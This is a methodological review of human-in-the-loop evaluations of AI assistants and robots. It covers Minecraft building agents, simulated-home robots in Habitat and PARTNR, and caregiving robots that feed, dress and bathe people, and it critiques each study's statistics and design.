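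An IGLU score may come from a recorded conversation rather than a live session with a person. In the silent task, the agent reads a past conversation between two people and tries to reproduce what they built. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (2021), the competition proposal, also included a plan to pair real players with trained agents. In a later project based on IGLU, *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (2023), the researchers simulated the human architect who helped the agent. Of these setups, only the live sessions planned in 2021 would be human-in-the-loop evaluations.

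Even a live test of this kind would show only whether the agent can follow instructions, not how much work it saves, because the architect does not build. Explaining a small house block by block may take longer than building it. To measure the work saved, a researcher would have to add a condition in which the architect builds the structure alone, and compare that time with the time needed to instruct the agent.

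### BASALT: people who judge recordings

The BASALT competition used human judges because its tasks were hard to define in code and the organisers could not write a program to score them. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) calls human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" for such tasks and warns that its results can vary a lot.

The organisers recorded the agents at work and showed judges pairs of videos of the same task in the same Minecraft world. For each pair, a judge decided which agent had done better. The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, to turn these decisions into a score for each agent on each task. They then put the scores on a common scale and averaged each agent's scores across tasks.

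The 2021 BASALT competition needed thousands of comparisons to produce a reasonably stable ranking of agents, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Even then, the standard deviation of an agent's score was about 0.7. If the errors in two agents' scores are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the scores is about 1.0, so agents less than two points apart are hard to separate with confidence.

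In 2022, the judges came from Mechanical Turk. *BEDD* (2023) includes the instructions they received and lists the questionnaire as taking roughly 15 minutes. The software chose the pairs of videos that would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking, which requires fewer judgements because nobody has to compare the best agent with the worst repeatedly. Judges also chose the more human-like player in each pair. Asking this separately is useful because an agent can do a task well while moving like a machine.

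Recordings have practical advantages over live sessions. Any number of judges can watch the same video, another laboratory can check their judgements later, and a slow connection on a judge's side cannot disrupt the recorded session. But judges never have to work with the agent, so they may hardly notice a misplaced block that would delay and frustrate a participant in a live session.

The two methods can be combined. After a study like the one by Laidlaw and colleagues, judges could watch pairs of recordings that show the same participant with different assistants, and decide which assistant got in the way more often. The participants' own ratings would still be better evidence of how it felt to work with each assistant.

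### Conversation and newer agents

Participants may also try to communicate in ways that the assistant does not understand. In *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft*, Allison, Luger and Hofmann (2017) studied this with 18 school-aged players, using a "Wizard of Oz" design in which a hidden person controls what looks like a program. They identified nine main ways the players tried to interact with the assistant and teach it. A pilot like this avoids the expense of training an assistant and can show researchers which signals a real one should understand.

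Newer agents can play far more of Minecraft than the assistants in the 2025 study could. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents completed the game. But beating the game is the same goal for everyone, so this result does not show that the agents could work out which house a particular person wants.

Some recent projects come closer to this problem but don't test how well an agent helps a live builder. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) tests how well AI agents work with one another under time pressure. *CollabBench* (2026) uses language models to imitate players with different personalities, and it criticises game evaluations that look only at efficiency. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), a human expert helps the agent, which asks for guidance when it lacks the knowledge for a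 task.

A new building study should therefore include a current language-model agent alongside the solo condition and the human expert. If the agent may ask questions, the expert should be allowed to as well, because otherwise the comparison would mix building skill with the benefit of conversation. The study would also have to record time, because participants place no blocks while they wait for the agent's replies or answer its questions, and a count of actions would not include that time.

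## Putting people into simulated homes with Habitat

Habitat 3.0 puts the participant and the assistant in a simulated, furnished home. The participant controls a human character, and the assistant is Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They can block each other in a hallway or head for the same object, as they might in a real home.

### The tool

Puig and colleagues split their human-in-the-loop tool into a server and a client. The server runs the simulation, computes the robot's decisions and moves the participant's character. The client runs on the participant's device, where it displays the home and sends the participant's input to the server. The heavy computation can therefore run on a powerful machine in the laboratory while the participant uses an ordinary laptop.

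The uses in this table are the ones Puig and colleagues suggest, and the last column adds some ordinary precautions.

| Client | Suitable for | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop program with keyboard and mouse | Small studies on a local computer | People who have trouble steering in 3D |
| Web browser | Large studies with many participants | Slow connections, which delay both the picture and the controls |
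| Virtual-reality headset | Studies that need more lifelike contact with the robot | Nausea; the cost of equipping each participant |

The tool supports headsets, but participants in the published comparison of robots used a keyboard and mouse, so the results don't show how people respond to a full-size robot that seems to stand next to them. A person who lets the robot pass within a few centimetres on a desktop screen might stop or step back when wearing a headset. This would take time, so a robot that saves steps on a desktop might save fewer in a headset.

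The tool can record a session and replay it later, including from another camera. A recording may contain only the main actions, such as walking to a table and picking up a cup, or the exact positions of bodies and objects throughout. If the participant and the robot collide in a doorway, the researcher can replay the collision from the participant's viewpoint to check whether the robot was visible, and from above to see who moved into whose path. These checks require exact positions, so it is safest to save them along with the main actions.

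The robot gets exact coordinates, while participants see markers that point towards the objects. Without the markers, people would have to search the house for objects that the robot could walk straight to. Any steps saved would then partly reflect the robot's better information. What people see still differs from what their simulated partners receive, which Puig and colleagues list as a limitation of the tool.

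A robot in the simulator can have "oracle" physical skills, with a map of the home and the ability to pick things up instantly and without fail, or learned skills, which sometimes fail. When Puig and colleagues replaced one robot's oracle skills with learned ones, its success rate with familiar simulated partners fell from 78% to 42%. Researchers should report which kind of skills the robot had when participants worked with it, because people may be much less patient with a robot that keeps dropping things.

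### Two robots that saved steps

Thirty people took part in the 2023 study. After a short introduction to the controls, each participant did the two-object rearrangement task ten times alone and ten times with each of two robots. The order varied between participants.

The two robots differed only in their training partners. The first, Learn-Single, learned alongside one simulated partner, and the pair settled on a fixed division of work in which the robot concentrated on one object. The second, Plan-Pop3, trained with three scripted partners, some of which moved one object and some both, so it had to adjust to what its partner was doing.

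| Measure | Alone | With Learn-Single | With Plan-Pop3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps (95% interval) | 1,253 (1,021–1,533) | 937 (763–1,147) | 1,015 (826–1,243) |
| Relative efficiency | 100% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects moved by the robot (95% interval) | – | 0.36 (0.33–0.39) | 0.44 (0.41–0.46) |
| Share of episodes with a collision (95% interval) | – | 0.12 (0.08–0.19) | 0.13 (0.08–0.20) |

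People finished significantly faster with either robot than alone (p < .0001 for each). Learn-Single's relative efficiency of 134% means that people needed 1.34 times as many steps alone as with the robot, so the robot saved them about 25% of the steps. Plan-Pop3 saved them about 19%.

The p-values are small even though the intervals for the mean steps overlap a good deal. The intervals are wide because some participants were much faster than others and some homes took longer to cross. The tests account for these differences with a statistical model fitted to all the episodes, so the intervals alone understate the evidence that the robots helped.

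The 78-step difference between the two robots was not quite significant (p = .053), so it is unclear whether Learn-Single is really faster with people.

Puig and colleagues compared the average for each condition because they could not calculate the saving for each episode. That would have required a participant to move the same two objects between the same places with and without the robot, and the participant would have been faster the second time from practice. The Minecraft study did allow a direct comparison, because participants repeated the same house.

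About one episode in eight included a collision between the robot and the participant's character. Over ten episodes, that is roughly one collision per participant with each robot, which would be alarming in a real home. A faster robot can also be less safe. In a test with simulated partners, Puig and colleagues removed the robot's ability to choose small movements, such as backing up or turning. The robot finished sooner because it no longer took time to make way, but it collided much more often, so it would have scored better in a study that counted only steps.

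### Why more work can save fewer steps

Plan-Pop3 moved a larger share of the objects than Learn-Single but apparently saved fewer steps. The difference in shares is clear because the two intervals do not overlap, but the difference in steps could be chance. An assistant can move more of the objects and still save fewer steps, because an episode lasts until the second object is in place, whoever carries it.

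Suppose a person working alone needs 600 steps to move each of two objects, or 1,200 in total. With a robot helping, the robot moves one object in seven episodes out of ten, taking 700 steps. The person moves the other object meanwhile, so these episodes end after 700 steps. In the other three episodes, the robot moves nothing and the person needs 1,200 steps. The average is 850 steps, and the robot has moved 35% of the objects.

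Another robot moves an object in nine episodes out of ten but takes 1,000 steps each time. The person finishes moving the first object after 600 steps and then has to wait, because the robot is holding the second. Episodes average 1,020 steps, even though the robot moves 45% of the objects. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the pattern in the study.

Other behaviors could produce the same result. A robot may hesitate while it infers which object the person wants, or block the person's way while they carry an object. It may take the nearer object and leave the long walk to the person, since every object counts equally toward the share. The averages do not show which of these happened with Plan-Pop3. A researcher could find out from the recordings by noting when the robot picks up its object, when the person finishes theirs, and how long one waits for the other.

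The shares also give a minimum for how often the robot moved neither object. A robot that moved one of the two objects in every episode would have a share of 0.50. Learn-Single's share of 0.36 means that people working with it moved both objects themselves in at least 28% of the episodes. For Plan-Pop3, the figure is at least 12%. The step count is the better guide for someone in a hurry, but someone who finds carrying things painful might prefer the robot that does more, even if they have to wait for it.

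### PARTNR: a robot guided by a language model

In the 2023 study, the task was always to move two objects. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator for tasks written in ordinary language, such as clearing the dirty plates or moving the candles before setting the table. Some tasks require a particular order or arrangement. Others include steps that only the human character can do, such as washing dishes or filling a cup. The objects may be anywhere in the house, so the team usually has to look for them.

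A language model chose the robot's next action from a list that included exploring a room, picking something up and waiting. It received the instruction, a description of what was known about the home so far and the history of actions. The study used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version worked from a prompt alone, while the 8-billion-parameter version was trained further on the larger model's successful runs.

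An outside company recruited and paid 129 adults in the United States, none of them experts. They watched a training video, did four practice tasks before each experiment and practised once more in the house where they would work. They took part through a web browser, with a small window showing their partner's view. In the condition with two people, one controlled the human character and the other the robot. Because the second person had to work with the robot's body, better teamwork cannot be explained by a more capable body.

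The team did 1,000 validation tasks, which researchers normally use while developing a system, and 1,000 test tasks, which they keep for the final check. The table shows the results for both sets. Its last column gives the share of necessary sub-tasks done by the robot or the person controlling it.

| Tasks | Team | Success | Mean steps | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
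| Validation | Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Validation | Person and larger model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Validation | Person and smaller model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |
| Test | One person | 89% | 3,938 | – |
| Test | Two people | 85% | 2,668 | 60% |
| Test | Person and larger model | 87% | 4,080 | 12% |
| Test | Person and smaller model | 87% | 3,403 | 26% |

Chang and colleagues report in their summary that people working with a robot guided by a language model needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. These figures match only the results for the smaller model on the validation tasks. With the larger model, people needed about 1.8 times as many steps as two people and 1.4 times as many as one person alone.

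On the test tasks, however, people with the smaller model needed about 14% fewer steps than people alone. The paper states that the robots slowed people down on these tasks too, but only the larger model did, by about 4%. Given the uncertainty the paper reports for each average, chance probably doesn't explain either the smaller model's reduction in steps on the test tasks or its increase on the validation tasks. Whether the smaller model helps people finish sooner therefore seems to depend on the tasks or on how the study was run.

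People working alone needed about 900 more steps on the test tasks than on the validation tasks, while people working with either model needed slightly fewer. Chang and colleagues suggest that the test tasks may have been harder, but that alone would probably have slowed people working with the models too. Practice may also have affected the results. If the participants shared the work evenly, each did nearly 80 tasks, or at least four hours of play at the reported three to five minutes per task. They would have been much better at the game by the end, and the description of the study does not include the order in which they played the conditions.

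A repeat of the study should therefore vary the order and report the results by how many tasks each participant had already done. It should also use the same rule in every condition for when to stop timing. In the automated runs, an episode ended when both characters had signaled that they were finished or had run out of time. If the sessions with people worked the same way, a robot that was slow to signal that it was finished could have added steps after the last plate was in place.

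### Retries and wasted effort

The success rates are higher than they would be on a first attempt, because participants could try each task up to three times and the software explained what had gone wrong after a failure. Chang and colleagues kept the successful attempt, or the most complete one if none succeeded. Someone repeating a task might also remember where the objects were, which would lower the step count. First-attempt results would be closer to what happens when a person asks a robot for help at home.

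The choice of tasks also favoured people. Participants checked the tasks with the same tool, and Chang and colleagues removed any that nobody could solve in six attempts. This makes sense because an impossible task, such as one that requires an object to be in two places at once, is useless as a test. But it means that people achieved the 93% success rate on tasks that at least one person had already solved.

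The paper contrasts this 93% with a success rate of 30% for teams of language models only. Those models had to recognise objects from camera images and used physical skills that often failed. Models of the same kind succeeded in 73% of the validation tasks when they had accurate information about the objects and reliable skills, so planning explains only part of the gap between 93% and 30%.

On the validation tasks, 15% of actions did not contribute to the task when two people worked together, compared with 9% when one person worked alone. The pairs still finished sooner because they worked in parallel. When a person worked with a robot, the figure was 12% with one model and 13% with the other, so unnecessary actions cannot explain why the robots were slower partners.

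The time to find the first object is more informative. On the validation tasks, people working alone first picked something up after 2,459 steps on average, about 300 steps later than people working with the smaller model, who took 2,165. After that, people alone needed only about 590 more steps, while people with the robot needed about 1,280. If both averages cover the same tasks, the robot helped with the search but the team lost that advantage later. Researchers would have to check the recordings to see whether people were waiting for the robot, correcting it or redoing parts of the task.

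### When the robot replies too slowly

A good decision can be useless if it arrives after the participant has moved the object. Response delay is therefore a confound in these studies, a second difference between the assistants that could explain their scores. Chang and colleagues found that the larger model took an average of 4.55 seconds per decision and the smaller one took 0.53 seconds.

In the automated runs on validation tasks, the larger model made about 15 decisions per task and the smaller one 13. At the measured speeds, those decisions add up to 69 seconds of waiting for the larger model and 7 for the smaller one, in tasks that took people three to five minutes. The larger model's wait may have been shorter in the sessions with people, because it ran on four graphics processors there and on two when its speed was measured. Still, even half a minute of idle time for the robot gives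 the person time to do much of its work.

This would help explain why the larger model did only 16% of the sub-tasks when working with people on the validation tasks, but about 60% with a simulated partner. A language model also guided the simulated partner, while a person can usually start the next step at once.

On the test tasks, the smaller model succeeded less often than the larger one with a simulated partner (51% against 63%), but people needed fewer steps when working with the smaller one. Chang and colleagues conclude that when the partner is a real person, a fast reply matters more than success in automated tests. Speed probably did matter, but the study cannot show how much, because the smaller model had also been trained on successful examples of these tasks, which may have made it a better partner at any speed.

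A researcher could separate the two explanations by having people work with the smaller model twice, once at its normal speed and once with about four seconds added to each decision. If the delay raised the number of steps to roughly the larger model's level, speed would explain most of the difference. If the number of steps barely changed, the extra training would be a more likely explanation. The researcher should not tell participants about the delay in advance, since they might plan around it.

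Pausing the game while the model decides also removes waiting time from the step count. This makes the comparison of decisions fairer, but the participant then works in a home that freezes every few seconds. A study of how useful the robot would be still needs a live condition.

In either case, the software should record when it sends the model a description of the home, when the reply arrives and when the robot begins to move. In a browser study, it also has to record when the participant's key presses reach the server, so that researchers can tell connection lag from a slow model. The published results should also name the hardware, because the same model can be a better or worse partner on different machines.

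Both models date from 2024, so the study is a poor guide to how well people would work with a robot that uses a current model. A newer model may plan better but decide more slowly if it reasons at length before acting. A new study should test such a model with the same tasks and interface, and recruit new participants to work alone and in pairs. Reusing the 2024 averages would mix differences between models with differences between participants.

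### Homes with a hidden goal

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tested an assistant that had to infer the goal, whereas the robots in the Habitat and PARTNR studies were told what to do. The assistant watched one recording of a simulated person doing a household task, then helped with the same task in a different home. In the tests with people, participants controlled the character by clicking on objects and choosing actions from a menu. Six people first did 30 tasks alone, with two people for each task. Twelve people then did the same tasks in 90 trials with one of three assistants, two of which used the inferred goal while the third pursued a random one. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the assistant knew the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it. The ratings agreed with the measured results, and the three assistants ranked in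 the same order as with a simulated partner. When the assistant had the wrong goal, people succeeded more often than the simulated partner because they left the disputed objects until last. However, the time saved was measured against other people's solo times, and with only two solo attempts per task, one unusually slow person could make all three assistants look good.

In the follow-up, *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), the assistant has no recording to learn from and must infer the goal while the person is already working. It keeps a set of possible goals and discards those that do not fit what the person does. If it has inferred that plates are needed but not which table they belong on, it can hand them to the person instead of choosing a table. It can also put back an object that turns out to be unnecessary.

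Ten people who had never used the system took part in 40 trials covering ten tasks. They worked alone or with one of three assistants, and did not know which one they had. The assistants again ranked in the same order as with a simulated partner. The new assistant's results with people and with the simulated partner did not differ significantly (p = .40), but ten tasks are too few to rule out a substantial difference. Each task was also attempted only once in each condition, which makes it hard to tell a good assistant from a quick participant. Separating the two would require several people to do each task, both alone and with help.

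## Testing caregiving robots in virtual reality and then in person

A robot that feeds, washes or dresses someone has to touch them, and they may be unable to push it away. Researchers therefore usually introduce people to such a robot in stages, starting where it cannot hurt anyone. The table combines the order several projects followed with some ordinary precautions. Every stage, including virtual reality, needs informed consent and approval from an ethics board.

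| Stage | What it can show | What to settle before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | Whether the robot moves sensibly around bodies of different sizes that lean and turn | Fix faulty movements; measure the real robot's forces on a manikin; test the stop button |
| Laboratory, volunteers without motor impairments | How real cloth, soap and food behave, and whether the contact is comfortable | Check that the force limits held in every trial and that the robot stopped on request; practise freeing someone from it |
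| Laboratory or office, people with motor impairments | Whether the robot suits their posture, their devices and the ways they can give commands | Make sure that each person can stop the robot unaided; prepare a caregiver to take over |
| Home | Whether the robot copes with changing light, furniture and routines, and whether its help is worth the effort of setting it up | Before researchers leave, check that the user and caregiver can deal with failures on their own |

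One feeding project with the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, moved through these stages over several years. In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016), five able-bodied participants ate yogurt with the robot's help. Henry Evans, who has severe quadriplegia (paralysis affecting the arms and legs), also operated the robot remotely to feed an able-bodied person. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes the later stages. Nine able-bodied participants used the system, followed by eight people with disabilities who had difficulty feeding themselves, and Evans used it to feed himself at home. The remote session is worth copying because it lets a future user test the controls while feeding someone who can easily pull their head back.

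### Eight people in virtual reality

The study of Assistive VR Gym by Erickson and colleagues belongs to the earliest stage. The participants were four women and four men, all able-bodied and aged 19 to 24. They sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed that matched the one they saw in the headset.

Each participant did 16 trials of 20 seconds each. They received help with feeding, drinking, itch scratching and bed bathing from two virtual robots, the PR2 and the Jaco (an arm mounted next to the person). Each robot used both its original control policies, the programs that turn what it senses into movements, and revised ones that the researchers trained after correcting the simulated body. The order varied between participants.

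A feeding or drinking trial counted as a success if at least 75% of the food or water reached the person's mouth. For scratching, the robot had to make at least 25 scratching motions near the itch, and for bathing, it had to wipe off at least 30% of the markers spread along the right arm. The results with simulated people come from 100 runs for each task and robot.

| Task and robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, participants | Revised policy, participants |
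|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |

With participants, average success across the eight pairings of robot and task rose from 33% with the original policies to 46% with the revised ones. Most of the gain came from the Jaco, which had never succeeded at drinking or scratching with its original policies, although its success at feeding fell. Neither robot ever wiped enough of a participant's arm to succeed at bathing with either set of policies. The revised policies earned higher rewards for bathing (−18 instead of −87 for the PR2 and −16 instead of −126 for the Jaco), so the robots probably came closer to the arm. Erickson and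 colleagues describe the revised policies as reasonable in all four tasks, which seems too generous for bathing.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. With eight participants and one trial each, a success rate must be a multiple of 12.5%, so 45% and 42% cannot be simple success rates, and the paper does not explain them.

An average over tasks can also hide a serious fault. With its original policies, the PR2 succeeded in 46% of trials with simulated people and 50% of trials with participants. It did better than expected at feeding and drinking, but in the bathing task it sometimes moved away from the person it was supposed to wash.

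Participants also rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that the robot had helped successfully, that its help felt comfortable, that they would feel safe if it were real, and that its speed was appropriate. Success ratings for the original policies were significantly below the neutral 4 (p < .05), averaging 3.3 for scratching and 1.2 for bathing. Success ratings for the revised policies were significantly above 4 (p < .001). The revised policies also scored significantly higher than the original ones on success, comfort and safety (p < .001 for each).

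The direction of these differences is believable, but the p-values are too small. With eight people and one average per person, the test in this study cannot give a p-value below .001, so the researchers must have counted trials as separate participants. The practice trials may also have helped the revised policies a little, because participants practised only with a revised policy before each task.

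### What was wrong with the simulated people

The simulated people in the original training had only one height per sex and held still throughout each trial, and only the position of the arm or head changed between trials. A real participant who had a shorter torso or leaned forward could therefore have their head and arms in positions that never occurred in training. This probably explains why the Jaco once moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the participant's arm.

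To train the revised policies, the researchers chose a torso length at random before each trial. The length, measured from the hip bone to the centre of the head, ranged from 50 to 70 cm for men and from 44 to 64 cm for women. They also turned each of the three waist joints to a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

They then compared the simulated bodies with the participants, whose torsos measured 51 to 58 cm. These differed significantly in length from the original simulated torsos (p < .001) but not from the revised ones (p = .29). The results for head position, which also reflects how people bend at the waist, were similar (p < .01 without waist variation and p = .26 with it). But the training bodies have to cover everyone the robot will meet, and none of the eight students in the study had a torso longer than 58 cm, so it is still unclear how well the revised policies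 work for taller people.

Participants in virtual reality could move their head, upper body and arms to get the help they needed, so they could lean towards a spoon that stopped short. Someone with quadriplegia may be unable to do this. Repeating some trials with participants keeping still would be an easy way to check how much this difference matters.

The virtual robots also received exact positions for the person's head or arm joints. A physical robot has to estimate them with its sensors, perhaps while a sleeve or blanket covers the arm. Because a virtual washcloth does not press on anyone's skin, the ratings of comfort and safety are partly guesses about how a real robot would feel.

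### Dressing: a robot that learned in simulation

In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a dressing policy in simulation and then used it on real people. The policy had to pull one sleeve up to the shoulder while the person held their arm still. They divided possible arm positions into 27 ranges, trained a separate policy for each by trial and error, and then trained a single policy to imitate all of them. They also randomly distorted the simulated view of the garment so that the policy would cope better with a real camera's imperfect view.

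The researchers first tried the robot on a manikin with its arm in one fixed position. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials with five garments. A comparison policy trained on all the arm positions at once failed in all 50.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 29 then took part, and the paper does not mention any of them having a motor impairment. Each did 30 trials, 25 with the main policy in five arm positions and five with the comparison policy. They did not know which policy was controlling the robot. A trial counted as a success if the sleeve covered a marker 80% of the way up the upper arm.

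| Trials | Policy | Success | Whole arm covered | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 425 with the main policy | Main | 57% | 86% | 71% |
| 85 with matching positions and garments | Main | 66% | 86% | 74% |
| 85 with matching positions and garments | Comparison | 1% | 63% | 26% |

The main result in the paper's summary is that the robot covered 86% of the arm on average, but the robot left the sleeve too low in 43% of trials. Because the forearm is easy to cover, the comparison policy covered 63% of the arm even though it almost never finished the task. Someone who needs to get dressed would probably care more about the success rate than the average coverage.

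Participants' ratings were also more generous than the results based on the marker. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot had successfully dressed the garment onto their arm. The median for the main policy was 5 ("somewhat agree"). In the matched trials, the comparison policy had a median of 3 ("somewhat disagree"), although it succeeded only once. People apparently gave some credit for a half-dressed arm. A question such as "Could you wear the garment like this?" would be less ambiguous.

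In one type of failure, the robot moved up and down without getting any further. In another, the garment caught on the arm, often at a bent elbow. Simulated cloth stretched more than the real garments and slid more easily, so a pull that worked in training could leave the garment stuck on a person. Even in the arm position most like the manikin's, the robot succeeded less often with people than with the manikin. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants' arms differed from the simulated ones and that people moved without noticing.

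They tested movement separately with one participant. The robot succeeded in three trials where the participant changed a joint angle by 5 degrees, but failed when the participant bent the elbow inwards by 10 degrees. It also succeeded in four trials with continuous arm movements of up to 10 cm. These results are encouraging, but there were far too few trials to show that the robot could dress someone with tremors or spasms.

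The robot also needed help that a caregiver would have to provide at home. It started out already holding the garment, and a researcher marked the participant's shoulder, elbow and hand in the camera image. The dressing itself took about 40 to 80 seconds.

Most participants had a sore arm after 30 trials, so the comparison policy got only five trials per person. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, including rest. People with weak or painful arms would need fewer trials and perhaps an armrest. The armrest would again raise the question of whether the robot can cope with an unfamiliar position.

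### Bathing: engineered movements and a learned eye

In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) built a bed-bathing robot that washes, rinses and dries a forearm. They modeled its movements on those of human caregivers, and occupational therapists checked them. The robot wipes with long strokes but pats the skin dry. A learned program uses ordinary and thermal images to distinguish dry, wet and soapy skin. They trained it on pictures of real people and of a heated manikin arm painted in six skin tones, rather than on data from a physics simulation.

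Eleven participants had no mobility limitations and were about 24 years old on average. The twelfth was a 45-year-old who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. Each participant did ten trials: three each of washing, rinsing and drying, and one in which the robot did all three in sequence.

Before the trials, a researcher lifted each participant's wrist and let the arm fall onto the bed. This gave them an idea of what limited arm control is like, so they could imitate it. This is useful preparation for stand-ins, but they can still tense the arm or pull it away.

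After the full wash, participants gave the robot an average of 4.83 out of 5 for comfort (±0.58) and 4.33 for performance (±0.78). If everyone gave a whole number, the comfort figures mean that eleven people answered 5 and one answered 3, which is neutral. It would be useful to know whether the 3 came from a student or from the only participant with a severe mobility limitation, which the average doesn't show.

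The study did not compare the robot with another robot or a human caregiver. Madan and colleagues assumed that an expert caregiver would get a perfect 5, but real caregivers might not. They also asked participants how well the robot had covered the arm instead of measuring the coverage. Photographs of the arm before and after each wash would show how much soap remained, including in places that the person lying on the bed could not see.

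The participant with multiple sclerosis naturally kept their arm turned palm down. The researchers had not adjusted the robot for this position, but it still completed all three tasks. The participant's main discomfort was from soap and water left under the arm, and they suggested that the robot also clean between fingers and toes. The robot plans its path from an image taken beforehand and cannot yet adjust to a tremor during the wash, so people with tremors would need a different version.

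### Whole meals outside the laboratory

A meal lasts much longer than a 20-second trial in virtual reality and involves more kinds of failure. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a robot arm that feeds people with a fork. The user selects a piece of food in the camera image, and a learned image program outlines it. Another program, which learns from its results during use, chooses one of seven ways to skewer the food. The researchers adjusted these movements by hand, starting from actions based partly on how people use a fork. The system was therefore mostly engineered, with some learned parts, and did not learn its movements in simulation.

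The team included two community researchers with quadriplegia, who helped design the system and co-authored the paper. One of them and five other participants each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. All six at least sometimes needed a caregiver's help to eat. The table counts each time a researcher had to step in, for instance to move the plate or restart the software.

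| Person | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Attempts that picked up food | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 79% | 1 | D |
| Participant 2 | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 65% | 10 | C |
| Participant 3 | 31 | 1 min | 69% | 7 | F |
| Participant 4 | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 88% | 3 | A+ |
| Participant 5 | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 79% | 1 | B+ |
| Community researcher | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 78% | 2 | A |

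People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. The researchers made the robot faster after the first meal, so Participant 1's time is not directly comparable with the others. Researchers intervened 24 times in 137 bites, or about once every six bites. They intervened at least once in every meal, so the robot was not ready to work unattended.

The ratings were more favourable. People generally felt more in control and more independent with the robot than when eating with a caregiver. Four of the five participants and the community researcher were confident they would remain safe. Five of the six people reported a mental workload below the questionnaire's published average of 37. The exception was Participant 3, who also gave the lowest usability grade. He could already feed himself some of the time and thought the robot would help people who could not use his technique.

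The community researcher then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals. In six meals, the robot brought roughly 80% or more of the bites to his mouth without his steering it, and in five meals, it picked up roughly 80% or more of the bites by itself. For the rest, he combined automatic movements with direct control.

Some problems at home had not come up in the earlier meals. A laptop, a mouth-operated joystick and the stop button left little room for the robot arm. Reflections from the participant's forehead interfered with the program that located his face, so a caregiver put a cap on him. When the program was unreliable, he steered the fork himself, and he found a starting position from which a single button press brought it to his mouth.

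He had hoped to work while eating breakfast but couldn't, because he types by dictation, which he cannot do while chewing, and he could not read while keeping an eye on the robot. Dinner in front of the television went well. An occupational therapist judged that with the robot he needed someone on standby rather than someone to feed him. But he said that if setting up the robot took too long, his caregivers could reasonably decide to feed him themselves.

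*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) also tested meals at home, with two care recipients who were community researchers on the project. Each ate three meals in different situations. The robot can switch between feeding, offering a drink and wiping the mouth, and users can ask for changes to its behaviour. A language model turns these requests into changes to structured plans, with limits intended to keep the changes safe. The two users and an occupational therapist new to the system all managed to personalise it. This is good evidence that the robot is adjustable, but a success rate for bites would still be needed to judge how well it feeds people.

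Eating with others can also change what people want from a feeding robot. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* argues that these robots should fit in with conversation and group behaviour, and results from *WAFFLE* (2025) support this. *WAFFLE* compared offering food at fixed intervals, when the person opened their mouth, and when wearable sensors indicated that they had stopped chewing. When 15 participants ate individually, only eight found the fixed intervals appropriate, while all 15 found each of the other methods appropriate. In company, 13 found the fixed intervals appropriate, 13 the wearable sensors and 11 the open-mouth method. Testing only with people eating alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how acceptable fixed intervals were at a shared table.

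### Force limits, stop buttons and consent

Training a robot to avoid force does not guarantee that it will do so. In the simulation used by Wang and colleagues, the policy lost reward when the garment pressed too hard on the arm:

r_f = −0.001 × max(f − f_max, 0)

Here, f is the total force of the garment on the person and f_max is a threshold. The penalty is zero up to the threshold and then grows with the extra force. A policy can still exceed the threshold if pulling harder earns enough reward from other terms. The researchers set f_max at 1,000 simulator units, which do not correspond to 1,000 newtons on a real arm. A physical robot therefore needs a separate limit, based on a force sensor, that stops the movement regardless of the policy's output.

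The feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues aborted a movement if the measured force exceeded 1 newton while approaching the face or 4 newtons during most other movements, with a higher limit for pushing the fork into food. A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate safety program checked 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button were connected and that nobody had pressed the button. The robot stopped if it received no all-clear for half a second, so a crash of the safety program would also stop it.

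Madan and colleagues protected participants by building four soft springs into the washing tool. The springs let the sponge tilt and give way against the arm, which helps when the force readings are inaccurate. They also showed participants the washing movement beforehand and reduced the force for anyone who found it uncomfortable. They set the force only once, and they acknowledge that a participant's preferences could change during the wash. Asking about the force again before each task would be an easy improvement.

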